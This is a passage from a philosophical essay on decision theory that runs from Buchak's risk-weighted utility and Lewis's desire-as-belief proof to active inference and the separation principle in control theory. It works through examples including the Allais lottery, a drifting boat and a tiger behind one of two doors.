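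The reply about notation is plausible for the square roots, because a rule translates each description into the other and both rank the outcomes in the same order of likelihood. It is less plausible for Holmes. If he now dreads Adler's escape and is delighted to hear that she is in danger, those feelings are evidence that his desires have changed. An interpretivist can count the feelings as part of the pattern, but then choices alone no longer determine beliefs and desires. Meacham and Weisberg stress that beliefs have many effects besides choices. A person who knows that cockroaches are harmless may still leave the room rather than brush one off the desk.

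The appeal to the best explanation also depends on people's preferences satisfying the axioms, which they often don't. Many people will drive across town to buy $50 worth of groceries for $40, but not to buy a $2,295 computer for $2,285. Meacham and Weisberg say it is hard to explain plausibly how both choices could maximise expected utility.

One could avoid the evidence by defining an agent's credences and utilities as whatever the theorem assigns to her. *What Are Preferences?*, a set of lecture slides, presents a view of this kind, on which the axioms implicitly define preference and subjective probability. Meacham and Weisberg object that this makes advice to maximise expected utility empty, because anyone who has credences and utilities in this sense necessarily maximises it. People who violate the axioms would have no credences or utilities.

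Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, agrees that the theorems don't guarantee that the probabilities match the agent's degrees of belief. He would rather start from degrees of belief that aim at the truth and work towards norms for preference. That may be a better foundation for decision theory, but it assumes that agents have degrees of belief.

### A third component

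The philosopher Lara Buchak holds that a rational agent can have an attitude to risk as well as credences and utilities. This attitude determines how much weight the agent gives to the chance of doing better than the worst outcome. For an act with two possible outcomes,

value = utility of the worse outcome + r(p) × (utility of the better outcome − utility of the worse outcome)

where p is the credence in the better outcome and r is the agent's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, this is just expected utility. If r(p) = p², the agent is cautious. Suppose a third woman accepts the forecast of a 0.15 chance of rain and values a soaking at 0. For someone who maximised expected utility, leaving the umbrella would be worth 8.5. For this woman it is worth 0.85² × 10, or about 7.2, so she takes the umbrella. The neighbour might wrongly conclude that she was recovering from pneumonia.

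A richer set of choices can reveal the difference. The economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known example, which works with a lottery of 100 tickets:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £1 million | £1 million | £1 million |
| B | Nothing | £5 million | £1 million |
| C | £1 million | £1 million | Nothing |
| D | Nothing | £5 million | Nothing |

Many people prefer A to B but D to C. This violates the sure-thing principle, because A and B differ only on the first eleven tickets, and on those tickets C pays the same as A and D the same as B. Buchak's formula yields these preferences if the utilities of nothing, £1 million and £5 million are 0, 1 and 2, and r(p) = p². A is then worth 1 and B about 0.99, while C is worth about 0.012 and D 0.02.

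Buchak's representation theorem uses weaker axioms than Savage's and derives three components, which are probabilities, utilities and an attitude to risk. This is awkward for anyone who hopes to derive exactly two. An agent whose preferences violate the sure-thing principle has a separate attitude to risk, so the number of components depends on whether good action requires that principle. Savage thought it did, but Buchak thinks a person can reasonably care about having a million for certain, and the mathematics doesn't settle their dispute.

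### Whether the numbers describe minds

Economists have used these theorems for decades while disagreeing about whether preferences, credences and utilities exist in people's minds. In 1938 Paul Samuelson began the tradition of revealed preference, which dropped the idea that people try to maximise some inner quantity such as pleasure. On the behavioural reading that grew out of it, saying that someone prefers tea to coffee just means that she chooses tea over coffee, or would if she had to choose. Completeness then holds automatically if she must always choose something.

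Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer gave a widely discussed defence of this reading in 2008. They held that economic models describe choices, not the brain, so findings in neuroscience cannot refute them. Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, thinks the best case for the behavioural reading is its generality. People choose by habit, on impulse, from duty and after long calculation, and economists have also applied the theory to rats and pigeons. If the choices are consistent, the same model can describe them all, whatever produces them.

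Daniel Hausman rejects this reading. For him, a preference is a judgement that one option is better than another, all things considered, and it helps to explain a choice because it is distinct from the choice. Franz Dietrich and Christian List also defend mentalism, the view that preferences and credences are real mental states. They compare these states to electrons, which nobody sees directly but which physicists accept because their best theories require them. On their view, a credence is a belief because it plays the part that beliefs play in explaining actions.

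Behavioural models predict well while circumstances stay similar, but mentalists can say more about what will happen when circumstances change. A model of the overtrained rat's choices might fit perfectly until the experimenter makes the food unpleasant. Dekel and Lipman (2010), in *How (Not) to Do Decision Theory*, argue that economic theory should provide understanding as well as predictions. A behaviourist can still reply that mentalists gain this predictive advantage only by finding out what produces the choices, which the theorem doesn't establish.

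Thoma is interested in everyday explanations too, but she denies that decision theory provides them directly. People explain why someone drank from a mug by saying that she wanted coffee. The options in a decision model must include everything that affects the choice, so the preference in the model has to be for drinking coffee in the morning, on a day when she isn't running late, with enough left for her flatmate. Thoma doubts that people generally have attitudes this detailed, even when they act deliberately and for good reasons. In her view, the preferences in a model summarise choices, and an observer can use the pattern in those choices to infer the simpler desires behind them.

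A mentalist might answer that the woman has the detailed preference in the sense that she would settle on it if she thought about it. But the theorem would then describe the judgements she would reach, and her simpler desires would help to explain them. Thoma's argument therefore counts against treating utilities as measurements of the desires people mention when they explain themselves, but not against beliefs and desires in general.

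The behavioural reading can't avoid beliefs entirely either. Thoma accepts that economists must describe an agent's options to fit the agent's beliefs about them, or a change of belief will look like an inconsistent choice. In an example from *What Are Preferences?*, someone opens a red door when one door leads to bananas and another to chocolate. An economist who records that the person chose bananas has assumed that the person expected to find them behind the red door.

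## Theories that treat desire as a kind of belief

If even economists who want to talk only about choices have to credit people with beliefs, perhaps decision theory needs only beliefs. Desires might themselves be beliefs about what would be good, or expectations about what will happen. The theory would then no longer separate beliefs from desires.

Lewis (1999), in *Desire as belief*, first published in 1988, describes a university department voting on two job candidates. Neiss is one voter's affable old friend. Meane is quite the opposite, but slightly better at philosophy. The voter wants Neiss for a colleague but votes for Meane because she believes that appointing Meane would be good, all things considered. Her belief seems to have moved her to act against her desire.

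Lewis, who sided with Hume, answered that some desires are "cold". The voter also wants to hire the best candidate, though she feels no enthusiasm about it. But an opponent can ask how this cold desire differs from the belief that hiring Meane would be good. Lewis tried to prove that the opponent's view conflicts with decision theory.

### Lewis's proof

Lewis called the opposing view "desire as belief" and turned it into an equation. For any proposition A, and for a rational agent with any credences,

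desirability(A) = credence(A is good)

Desirability is Jeffrey's measure of how welcome the news of A would be, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the voter is 50% sure that Meane's appointment would be good, its desirability for her is 0.5.

Lewis's first proof was complicated, but he gave a simpler one in a second paper, *Desire as belief II* (1999), which first appeared in 1996. It has four steps:

1. The equation must hold both before and after the agent learns something, because it applies to any rational credences.
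2. Learning that A is true does not change how desirable A is. Philosophers call this assumption invariance.
3. It follows that learning A cannot change the agent's credence that A is good. The two propositions must be independent, so that her credence that A is good is the same as her credence that A is good given A.
4. This independence must survive whatever she learns. But it doesn't survive learning that "either A is true or A is good". That news rules out the case in which neither is true, which raises her credence that A is good but leaves her credence that A is good given A where it was.

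Suppose the voter has credence 0.5 that Meane will get the job and credence 0.5 that the appointment would be good, and treats the two as independent. A colleague then tells her that either Meane has the job or the department has passed up a good appointment.

| Possibility | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|
| Meane gets the job, and this is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Meane gets the job, and this is not good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
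| Meane doesn't get the job, but it would have been good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Meane doesn't get the job, and it would not have been good | 1/4 | 0 |

Her credence that the appointment would be good is now 2/3, so by the equation its desirability is also 2/3. If she then learns that Meane has the job, her credence that this is good drops to 1/2, so its desirability must also drop to 1/2. But by the second step, learning that Meane has the job cannot change how desirable it is.

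Lewis concluded that the equation is false, since he would not give up the standard rule for updating credences. Weakening the equation doesn't help much, because, as Hájek and Pettit (2004) point out in *Desire Beyond Belief*, the two sides can fail to be even nearly equal or proportional.

### Changing the equation or the meaning of "good"

In the example, the voter's credence that the appointment is good *given that Meane gets the job* stays at 1/2. *Defending desire-as-belief* (Price 1989) therefore replaces Lewis's equation with one that uses this conditional credence, and the proof no longer applies.

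In Campbell's (2017) reconstruction in *Against Lewis on ‘Desire as Belief’*, Lewis answered that Price's version amounts to saying that all rational agents want the same objective good, so two voters with the same evidence and starting credences could never differ in what they want. Campbell thinks Price could avoid this by allowing each agent a different standard for what is good. But if two voters agree about every fact, and one's standard is good company while the other's is good philosophy, then whatever makes their standards differ functions as a desire.

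Campbell also raises his own objection to the proof. He argues that if the equation is true, a person's credence that A is good must equal her credence that something good happens given A. On this view, "A is good" is not an ordinary proposition that can be true or false independently of A, and Lewis begs the question by treating it as one. Campbell acknowledges that Lewis argued in 1976 that no proposition can systematically match a conditional credence in this way. He replies that the 1976 result is controversial and would in any case be a different argument against the thesis. If that result is right, though, Campbell's objection does not help the thesis.

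Hájek and Pettit keep Lewis's equation but deny that "A is good" expresses the same proposition before and after the agent learns something. On one view in ethics, a voter who calls the appointment good means that she approves of it. The meaning of "good" then depends on the speaker's attitudes, just as the reference of "I" depends on who is speaking. When the colleague's news changes the voter's credences, "the appointment is good" can express a different proposition, in which her credence is still 1/2.

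Lewis had anticipated this move and thought it too easy, because if a theorist may choose a new proposition each time, some proposition will have the right credence. Hájek and Pettit answer that the choice need not be arbitrary, because several established theories of ethics already let the meaning of "good" or "right" depend on the speaker's attitudes or credences. But these theories have trouble with disagreement. If one voter says the appointment is good and another denies it, each is reporting her own approval or disapproval, and both reports can be true. Hájek and Pettit suggest that the voters still have something to discuss if they assume that people like them should end up with the same attitudes.

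This reply may successfully defend the equation, but it also makes it less of a challenge to Hume. If "good" means "I approve of it", the voter's belief is about an attitude she has anyway, and that attitude looks very much like a desire. Hájek and Pettit recognise this, and think Hume meant to separate desires from beliefs about a world that doesn't depend on those desires.

### Whether learning A changes its desirability

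Bradley and Stefánsson (2016), in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, reject the second step of the proof. In Jeffrey's theory, the desirabilities of a proposition and its negation, weighted by the agent's credences, average to the desirability of no news, which is 0 by convention. Suppose someone is 99.9% sure that she will survive the day. If the news that she will survive has a desirability of 1, the news that she won't has a desirability of −999. The good news becomes less desirable as she grows surer of surviving, and its desirability is 0 once she is certain.

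Invariance is therefore false in the theory Lewis used to state his proof. Changing the scale to run from 0 to 1 moves the neutral point but doesn't remove the conflict. A believer in objective value may object that how good something is shouldn't depend on how likely it is. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that only the numbers shift, because Jeffrey's theory measures them from the neutral point. The agent's ranking of complete possibilities can stay the same.

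Lewis defended invariance by imagining possibilities so detailed that they settle every relevant question, including what is good. Suppose that pain were the only good thing and everyone were about to be in excruciating pain. Lewis said that he would have to call this good, regardless of his own opinion of pain, because the description stipulates that pain is good. Bradley and Stefánsson answer that a possibility this detailed would also have to specify how good it is that pain is good, and ultimately how good the possibility itself is. Someone can believe that it would be good if it rained tomorrow without accepting propositions that specify their own goodness.

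Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, try to keep both the equation and invariance by separating propositions about facts from propositions about value. If the equation covers only factual propositions, and the agent treats facts and values as independent and learns only facts, the equation and invariance never conflict. The colleague's news broke that independence because it mixed a fact about the appointment with a judgement of its value.

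This restriction rules out some ordinary reasoning. If the department usually appoints well, its choice of Meane is some evidence that the choice was good, so the voter might well think better of the appointment after learning that the department made it. Bradley and List accept that facts and values may be correlated in this way, and say that a defender of the equation should then give up invariance instead.

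### Degrees of goodness

Bradley and Stefánsson think that Lewis's proof fails, but they also reject his equation. They imagine a sailing trip on which two close friends, Ann and Bob, fall overboard. Anyone would be almost certain that saving Ann would be good, so by the equation its desirability is close to 1. Saving both friends seems about twice as desirable as saving one. The equation then requires a credence close to 2 that saving both would be good, but no credence can exceed 1. A defender could avoid this by limiting the credence that saving Ann is good to at most 1/2. With six friends in the water, the limit would be 1/6.

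The equation fails here because it lets things be only good or not good. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, proposes that a rational person desires things according to their *expected* goodness:

desirability(A) = the sum, over all degrees of goodness, of degree × credence(the world is good to that degree, given A)

If an agent is almost certain that saving one friend is good to degree 5 and that saving both is good to degree 10, then saving both is about twice as desirable to the agent, and no credence exceeds 1.

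Broome's formula also has a technical problem, because in Jeffrey's theory learning A changes the left side but not the right side, which already assumes A. Bradley and Stefánsson avoid this by letting the content of the propositions about goodness change as the agent learns, much as Hájek and Pettit did. Nissan-Rozen (2015), in *A triviality result for the "desire by necessity" thesis*, proves that the expected-goodness view and three other reasonable conditions can hold together only in trivial cases.

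Broome thinks that Humeans and their opponents can both accept his formula, because it doesn't specify what makes one world better than another. Humeans think that goodness ultimately depends on what people desire, and anti-Humeans deny this. So the formula requires credences and a scale of goodness, just as expected utility requires credences and utilities, but it doesn't determine whether the scale comes from belief.

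All of these equations require only that a rational agent's desires *match* her beliefs, and Bradley and Stefánsson note that Humeans such as Michael Smith could accept this. Desires can match beliefs and still be distinct from them. In *Desire as Belief*, Alex Gregory makes the stronger claim that to want to do something just is to believe that one has a reason to do it. This doesn't commit him to Lewis's equation, because a person can be certain that she has a slight reason or doubtful that she has a strong one. The strength of her desire could match how strong she believes the reason to be, instead of how confident she is that she has it.

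Animals are a problem for this view. Rats that pass the desire test seem to have wanted the food, but it is hard to credit them with beliefs about reasons. A defender might say that a rat can believe that pressing the lever is worthwhile without having the concept of a reason. But the fewer concepts such a belief requires, the harder it is to distinguish from a desire.

### Preferences as expectations

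Active inference, a theory of perception and action associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, is another proposal for merging belief and desire. It treats an agent as reducing the mismatch between its internal model and its surroundings, either by revising its expectations or by acting to make them come true. The theory comes from the free energy principle, which Millidge (2021) describes in *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* as a general mathematical theory of systems that maintain a separation from their environment.

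Instead of a reward function, an active inference agent has a probability distribution over observations, with the highest probabilities on the observations it prefers. It chooses the plan with the lowest expected free energy. Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, gives the most common formula. With the signs reversed, so that higher is better, it is

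score(plan) = expected log of the preferred probability + expected information gain

The agent calculates the first part by predicting what it would observe under the plan, taking the logarithm of the probability that its preferences assign to each observation, and averaging the results. The second part measures how much the agent expects its observations to change its beliefs about the hidden state of the world.

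The first part translates directly into rewards. If an agent's preferences assign 0.9 to feeling warm and 0.1 to feeling cold, their logarithms are about −0.11 and −2.30, which differ by ln 9, or about 2.2. If only this part mattered, the agent would choose like one that receives a reward of 2.2 for warmth and 0 for cold. Raising e to the power of each reward and dividing by the total recovers the original 0.9 and 0.1.

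The same translation turns the utilities of 10 for a dry walk without the umbrella, 8 for carrying it and 0 for a soaking into probabilities of about 0.88, 0.12 and 0.00004. The last figure is not a forecast, since the woman may think she has a 0.3 chance of getting soaked if she leaves the umbrella at home.

The translation also makes the scale of the utilities matter, which it doesn't in ordinary decision theory. Doubling all three utilities would double the differences between outcomes but leave information gain unchanged, so an active inference agent would be less willing to give up comfort for knowledge.

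### Removing desire or renaming it

In 2020 Daniel Yon, Cecilia Heyes and Clare Press objected that theories of this kind leave important parts of cognition and behaviour unexplained. Heyes and Dickinson had earlier proposed tests for belief and desire that distinguish a rat that no longer expects food from one that no longer wants it. A theory based only on expectations needs some way to make the same distinction.

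The familiar dark room puzzle raises the same worry. An agent that aims only to have its expectations met could shut itself in a dark room, where nothing would surprise it, so a theory of this kind has to explain why people don't.

Ryan Smith, Maxwell Ramstead and Alex Kiefer replied in 2022 that active inference models of decisions do contain desires, although no term in the mathematics has that name. The models represent what the agent desires and how strongly. Smith and colleagues demonstrated this with simulations of an agent that leaves a dark room for different reasons, and distinguished a drive for information from a drive for reward. The two parts of the score allow for separate reasons to leave. An agent can leave because it prefers what it would observe outside, even if it would learn nothing, or because it expects to learn something, even if it has no preference between light and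 dark.

Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer make an exception for models of bodily movement. In these models, the brain expects the arm to rise, and the muscles make the expectation come true. They think such an expectation need not be a desire in the everyday sense.

Their reply is convincing for decisions. When the room is colder than the agent predicted, the agent revises its prediction but keeps its preference for warmth, so it turns on the heater. Michael Smith drew the same distinction between belief, which gives way to contrary evidence, and desire, which persists and guides action. Like the prediction, the preference is written as a probability distribution, but that doesn't make it a belief, because the preference isn't mistaken when the room is cold.

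### What information is worth

Wei shows that the second part of the score makes a smaller difference between active inference and ordinary decision theory than it seems to. He compares active inference with the best policy in a POMDP, where the agent sees only signs of the true state. That policy already seeks information whenever doing so will improve later choices.

Suppose the needle on the woman's barometer falls on four days in ten, so the overall chance of rain is 0.3. If she never looks at it, she should carry the umbrella every day, for an average of 8. If she looks, she gets 8 on days when the needle falls and an average of 9 on days when it rises, or 8.6 overall. Looking is worth 0.6 to her, and a good plan accounts for this without any special reward for curiosity.

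Wei also considers a naive planner, which plans as if future observations would never change its beliefs and so has no reason to look at the barometer. He explains that an active inference agent does better because information gain gives it a reason to look. He proves a limit on how far such an agent can fall short of the best policy, and concludes that active inference approximates that policy.

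Information gain only approximates the value of information, because it doesn't depend on whether the information is useful. Looking at the barometer gives a gain of about 0.15, measured in natural logarithms, as the preferences are. The gain would be the same for the woman recovering from pneumonia, who carries her umbrella whatever the needle shows. Looking has no value for her, but an active inference agent in her position would still have a small reason to look.

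### Wishful thinking

If preferences were beliefs about what will happen, an agent could satisfy them by fooling itself. Suppose that a single distribution served as both forecast and preference. An agent that preferred warmth to cold by 0.9 to 0.1 would then start out 90% sure that the room was warm. If a thermometer that is right four times in five read "cold", the agent would still be 69% sure that the room was warm, and might leave the heater off. An agent that started out 50% sure would be only 20% sure after the same reading.

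The models that Wei describes avoid this mistake by using one distribution for what the agent predicts and another for what it prefers, but they thereby give up treating desire as a kind of belief. There is also a practical reason to keep the two separate, since an agent that lets its preferences distort its estimates will often choose badly by those same preferences. The students who argued the motorcyclist's side of the lawsuit made a mild version of this mistake when they predicted an award that suited them, and some of them lost an accuracy bonus as a result.

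This reason applies only to agents that estimate the state of the world. The lodger who follows the umbrella card cannot mistake a wish for a forecast, because the card contains no wishes or forecasts.

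## Control theorems that separate estimating from acting

The lodger can do without forecasts because his problem is so small. His barometer has two positions and yesterday's reading doesn't matter today, so his card needs only two lines. But a ship's autopilot gets readings that are all slightly wrong, and earlier readings help to correct later ones, so its card would need a line for every possible history of readings and steering corrections.

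As in the barometer example, the general problem in control theory is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward. (Engineers often minimize a cost instead, which is a reward with the sign reversed.) A policy only links histories to actions, so this definition doesn't mention beliefs. But a wide class of these problems has a separation principle, a theorem that one can build an optimal policy from one part that estimates the state and another that chooses the action.

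Theorems like this are unusual, because solving the parts of a problem separately seldom solves the whole. Two people may each pack an ideal suitcase, only for the suitcases not to fit in the car together. Claude Shannon's theory of communication contains a similar exception. Under mild conditions, one team of engineers can work out how to compress messages while another works out how to protect them from noise, and nothing is lost by working separately.

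### A boat that drifts off course

The cleanest separation theorem covers linear-quadratic-Gaussian problems. In these problems, the state and the action have proportional effects that add up (linear), penalties grow with the square of an error (quadratic), and random disturbances follow the bell curve (Gaussian).

Suppose a helmsman can't see how far his boat has drifted from its course. Before he looks at his instrument, his best estimate of the drift is 0, with a variance of 1. The instrument shows the drift plus an error that also has a variance of 1, and it reads 2. He then chooses a steering correction, which adds to the drift, and pays this cost:

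cost = (drift + correction)² + correction²

The first term is the penalty for being off course afterwards, and the second is the effort of steering.

He begins with the estimate. He should weight the reading by the variance of the drift divided by the total variance of drift and error, which is 1 ÷ (1 + 1) = 1/2. His estimate therefore moves halfway from 0 to 2, to 1. A variance of 1/2 remains.

Next he chooses the correction u. Its expected cost is (1 + u)² + 0.5 + u², which is lowest at u = −0.5. The constant term, 0.5, comes from his remaining uncertainty and is the same for every correction, so he can ignore it and steer as if the drift were exactly 1. This is certainty equivalence, the special case in which an agent may act on its best single estimate as if that estimate were the true state.

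If only the effort of steering changes, so that the effort term is 3 × correction², he should want to steer less. If instead only the instrument gets worse, so that its error has a variance of 3, he should trust it less.

| | Estimate after a reading of 2 | Control rule | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original problem | 1 | −1/2 × estimate | −0.5 |
| Effort weight raised to 3 | 1 | −1/4 × estimate | −0.25 |
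| Noise variance raised to 3 | 0.5 | −1/2 × estimate | −0.25 |

The change in what he wants affects only the control rule, and the change in his evidence affects only the estimate. This pattern follows from the mathematics here, whereas experimenters looked for it in rats by damaging one state and checking whether the other still worked.

However, both changes lead to the same correction, whatever the reading. The best correction in both cases is −1/8 of the reading, so a deckhand who has memorised "steer back by an eighth of the reading" will do as well as either helmsman, without estimating the drift or having a view about effort.

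On a longer voyage the deckhand's rule stops working, since the best correction depends on all the earlier readings, but the helmsman's two parts still work. If he will have a second chance to steer, any drift he leaves now will be penalized again later, so his first correction should be −0.6 instead of −0.5. His estimate is still 1, so after correcting he predicts a drift of 0.4. Suppose new disturbances raise the variance back to 1 and the next reading is −0.4. He moves halfway from 0.4 to −0.4, gets an estimate of 0, and leaves the wheel alone. He doesn't need the first reading again, because his estimate already contains everything useful in it.

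This way of updating an estimate is the Kalman filter. According to the summary of the separation theorem in *A Pontryagin Maximum Principle on the Belief Space for Continuous-Time Optimal Control* (2025), an engineer gets the best control by combining a Kalman filter with the controller that would be best for an agent who could see the whole state. The engineer can therefore design the controller without knowing about the instrument's errors, and the filter without knowing the purpose of the voyage.

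### A tiger behind one of two doors

Most problems are not linear or Gaussian, and in most of them a single best estimate isn't enough. The general case is the POMDP, which Baker and colleagues used to model the hungry student. It specifies the hidden states, the actions and observations, how the state changes after each action, how likely each observation is in each state, the rewards, and the starting probabilities.

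In a standard example, a tiger is behind one of two closed doors and a prize is behind the other, with each arrangement equally likely at the start. A woman can open either door, which ends the game, or listen, which loses her 1 point. When she listens, she hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time. She gains 10 points if she opens the door to the prize and loses 100 if she opens the door to the tiger. She plays once, and later rewards count as much as earlier ones.

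Her belief state is the probability she assigns to each arrangement, given everything she has observed and done so far. After each action and observation she updates it in two steps:

1. Predict. For each possible new state, add up the probability of reaching it from each old state, weighted by her belief in that old state.
2. Correct. Multiply each prediction by the probability of the new observation in that state, then divide by the total so that the results add up to 1.

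This tiger stays where it is, so the first step changes nothing. If she hears it on the left, the second step gives

0.5 × 0.85 ÷ (0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.15) = 0.85

as her credence that it is on the left. A second sound from the left raises this to 0.97, and a third to 0.995. If the tiger changed doors one time in ten between sounds, prediction would matter. Her 0.85 would first slip to 0.78, and the second sound would then raise it only to 0.95.

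A sound from the right cancels one from the left, so her belief state depends only on the lead, which is the number of sounds from the left minus the number from the right. Twenty sounds have over a million possible histories but only 21 possible leads. *Recursive Filtering and Stochastic Control under Finite Partition-Based Observations* (2026) explains that the history grows without limit, and that belief states solve this problem by replacing the history.

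She loses nothing by forgetting the history. Suppose two histories lead to the same belief state. Any given action then has the same expected reward after both, and any given observation has the same probability of following it. The next belief state depends only on the current one, the action and the observation, so it will also be the same after both. The best plan after one history is therefore also the best after the other. Statisticians call a summary like the belief state a sufficient statistic.

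The belief state also doesn't depend on why she acted as she did. Levine points out that the history already includes her actions, so the policy that produced them makes no further difference. Someone who listened twice because of a coin toss should end up with the same credences as someone who listened twice out of caution. If credences did depend on the policy, she couldn't work out what to believe until she had settled how to act.

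The control theorist Karl Johan Åström set out this approach in 1965, and Richard Smallwood and Edward Sondik developed it in 1973 for problems with finitely many states, actions and observations. Engineers also call the general result a separation principle. *Sensor Management in Multi-Stage Stochastic Control Problems with Imperfect State Information* (2025) describes the belief state as a "state-of-information" that has the same form at every stage of the problem. Whether the principle applies depends mainly on which data the controller has when it decides. The woman at the doors meets this condition because she has heard every sound and remembers what she needs from each. The separation fails in some problems because they break this condition or others.

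### Choosing with a belief state

Once the woman has a belief state, she can treat it as the state of her problem, because she knows how sure she is of the tiger's location even though she can't see the tiger. This turns the POMDP into a belief MDP. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a decision problem over time in which the agent sees the true state.

The best value she can expect from a belief state b satisfies the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

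V(b) = the highest, over all actions, of [expected immediate reward + the sum, over all observations, of probability(observation) × V(next belief state)]

If later rewards counted for less, a discount factor would also multiply the sum. Opening a door ends the game, so its value is the expected reward. Listening has a reward of −1 and leads to a new belief state.

When the left leads by two sounds, her credence is 0.97, and opening the right-hand door is worth 0.97 × 10 − 0.03 × 100, or about 6.7. If she listens again, the sound will come from the left with probability 0.83, giving a lead of three and a value of 9.4, or from the right with probability 0.17, giving a lead of one and a value of 6.2. Listening is worth 0.83 × 9.4 + 0.17 × 6.2 − 1, or about 7.8, so she should listen.

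Here are the values for each lead, along with those for a harmless tiger that costs her nothing:

| Lead | Credence | Tiger costs 100: open | Tiger costs 100: listen | Tiger costs 0: open | Tiger costs 0: listen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | −45 | **5.2** | 5 | **7.5** |
| 1 | 0.85 | −6.5 | **6.2** | **8.5** | 8.1 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 6.7 | **7.8** | **9.7** | 8.7 |
| 3 | 0.995 | **9.4** | 8.6 | **9.9** | 8.9 |

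If the tiger is harmless, she should open a door after one sound, but if it is dangerous, she should wait until she has heard three more sounds from one side than from the other. Her credences after the same sounds are equal in both cases, because the rewards play no part in updating them.

Certainty equivalence fails here. After one sound from the left, her best guess is that the tiger is on the left. If she treated that guess as certain, she would open the right-hand door immediately and lose 6.5 on average. The belief she acts on therefore has to include how unsure she is.

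Smallwood and Sondik showed that, for problems with a limited number of steps, she doesn't have to solve the equation separately for each of the infinitely many credences between 0 and 1. The value of any fixed plan is a straight line when plotted against her credence. If p is her credence that the tiger is on the left, opening the right-hand door is worth 110p − 100. Listening once and then opening the door away from the sound is worth −7.5 for every p. With a limited number of steps there are only finitely many plans, and the best value at each credence is the height of the highest line there.

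The number of lines can still grow enormously, so separation organises the general problem without making it easy to solve. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) notes that solving a belief MDP exactly is PSPACE-hard even over a limited number of steps, which makes an efficient general method very unlikely, and that no general method exists for an unlimited number of steps. In practice, programs approximate the solution, for example by considering only a representative sample of belief states.

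### From the theorems to beliefs and desires

*Feedback is central to agency*, a post by Alex Flint on the forum LessWrong, calls it remarkable that agency can, in general, be factored into perception and planning. Flint describes beliefs as a by-product of this factoring, squeezed in between the two. Writing on the same forum has since based a fuller derivation on the separation theorems:

1. Start from one problem, which is to find the policy that earns the most reward.
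2. By the separation theorems, some optimal policy consists of an updating part and a choosing part.
3. All that passes from one part to the other is the belief state.
4. The rewards affect only the choosing part.
5. So the updating part is where beliefs form, and the choosing part is where desires operate.

On this argument, beliefs and desires emerge as properties of optimal solutions to problems about behaviour, so we don't have to assume at the start that agents have them. Explaining action by beliefs and desires would then be not just a habit of description but a match for the structure of one good way to act.

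The derivation improves on the representation theorems in one respect. Savage's theorem leaves open whether an agent really has credences and utilities, whereas a separation theorem describes two working parts and proves that an agent with those parts would act as well as possible.

The argument explains desires less well, because it assumes a reward function from the start. Its defenders accept that it explains only why an agent can keep its desires separate from its beliefs, not why it has desires. They would need a different kind of argument, perhaps one based on natural selection, to explain where the rewards come from. Whether every goal can be expressed as a reward is a separate question.

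The first step also takes probabilities as given. The tiger problem stipulates that the woman's hearing is right 85% of the time. She doesn't need to learn this, and the theorem doesn't show how she could. She derives a belief about this particular tiger from general facts that the problem supplies.

The choosing part also contains facts, which is a further difficulty in calling it the place where desires operate. Suppose the rudder is worn, so that each unit of effort moves the boat only half as far. The best correction after a reading of 2 is now −0.4. The estimate of the drift is still 1 and the helmsman wants the same thing as before, but his control rule has changed because of a fact about the rudder. In the umbrella example, the belief that it may rain belongs to the updating part, but the belief that umbrellas keep people dry belongs to the choosing part, along with the wish to stay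 dry.

In the tiger problem, the rule for choosing an action depends even on facts about the senses. Suppose a keeper's tip has left two women 97% sure that the tiger is on the left, and one of them is deaf. The woman who can hear should listen again, as the table shows. The deaf woman would lose 1 by listening and learn nothing, so she should open the door on the right. The women have the same belief about the tiger and the same desires, but different control rules.

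A change in goals requires a new choosing part but not a new updating part, because updating doesn't depend on the rewards. A change in the world can require changing both, because the choosing part generally depends on the rewards and on everything the updating part depends on. The helmsman's control rule doesn't depend on how noisy his instrument is, but that is a special feature of linear-quadratic-Gaussian problems.

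The theorem guarantees only a rule from belief states to actions. "Open a door at a lead of three" is such a rule. It combines the danger of the tiger and the sharpness of the woman's hearing without representing them separately, much as a single stored value for a lever combines the chance of food and its worth. A defender can reply that the part that chooses actions could hold a world model and a reward function separately and work out the best action from them when needed. Such an agent would have a desire that one could change without changing any belief, but the theorem does not guarantee this structure.

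### When a machine counts as having beliefs

If the division belongs to optimal solutions, one could look for it in a machine by checking whether the machine solves a problem in this way. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, give an exact version of this check. They consider a machine with inputs, internal states and outputs. An interpreter assigns a belief state to each internal state and chooses a POMDP for the machine to be solving. The interpretation is consistent if two conditions hold:

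- Whenever an input moves the machine to a new internal state, the new belief state is the one that Bayes' rule gives.
- The machine's output is always the best action for the chosen POMDP, given that belief state.

A box at the two doors might contain only a counter. It adds one for each sound from the left and subtracts one for each sound from the right. When the count reaches three or minus three, the box opens the door opposite the side with more sounds. Nothing in the box looks like a probability, but if we read a count of two as a credence of 0.97, both conditions hold, so the box is an agent in Biehl and Virgo's sense.

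Dennett asks whether the intentional stance improves prediction. Biehl and Virgo apply a stricter standard by asking whether the system's physical workings allow the interpretation. Block's enormous conversation table would have to meet this standard too. A system's beliefs have to be consistent with the model the interpreter has given it, but they don't have to be true, so the counter would pass even in a room with no tiger.

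The rewards are also part of the interpretation, and nothing in the box has to correspond to them. The same counter would be optimal if the penalty for the tiger were 200 instead of 100. So passing the test doesn't show how strongly the box wants to avoid the tiger, and the test constrains the interpretation's desires much less than its updating. To pass, a system must also do exact Bayesian updating and choose perfectly, which would rule out people. Biehl and Virgo say they make their commitments to keep the definition precise, and they don't claim that all agents are rational or have beliefs and goals.

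### Why these two parts

Wei Dai asked on the forum why preferences divide into beliefs and values at all, years before anyone there drew on these theorems. *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* raises the possibility that the division is an accident of human evolution and not a feature of every rational mind. Dai doesn't claim this is likely, only that nobody understood the matter well enough to rule it out.

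The post splits the puzzle in two. One part is why people's preferences fit expected utility even roughly. Explaining that fit requires something like Savage's sure-thing principle. The separation theorems can't explain it, because they start from the problem of maximising an *expected* total, which already assumes expected utility.

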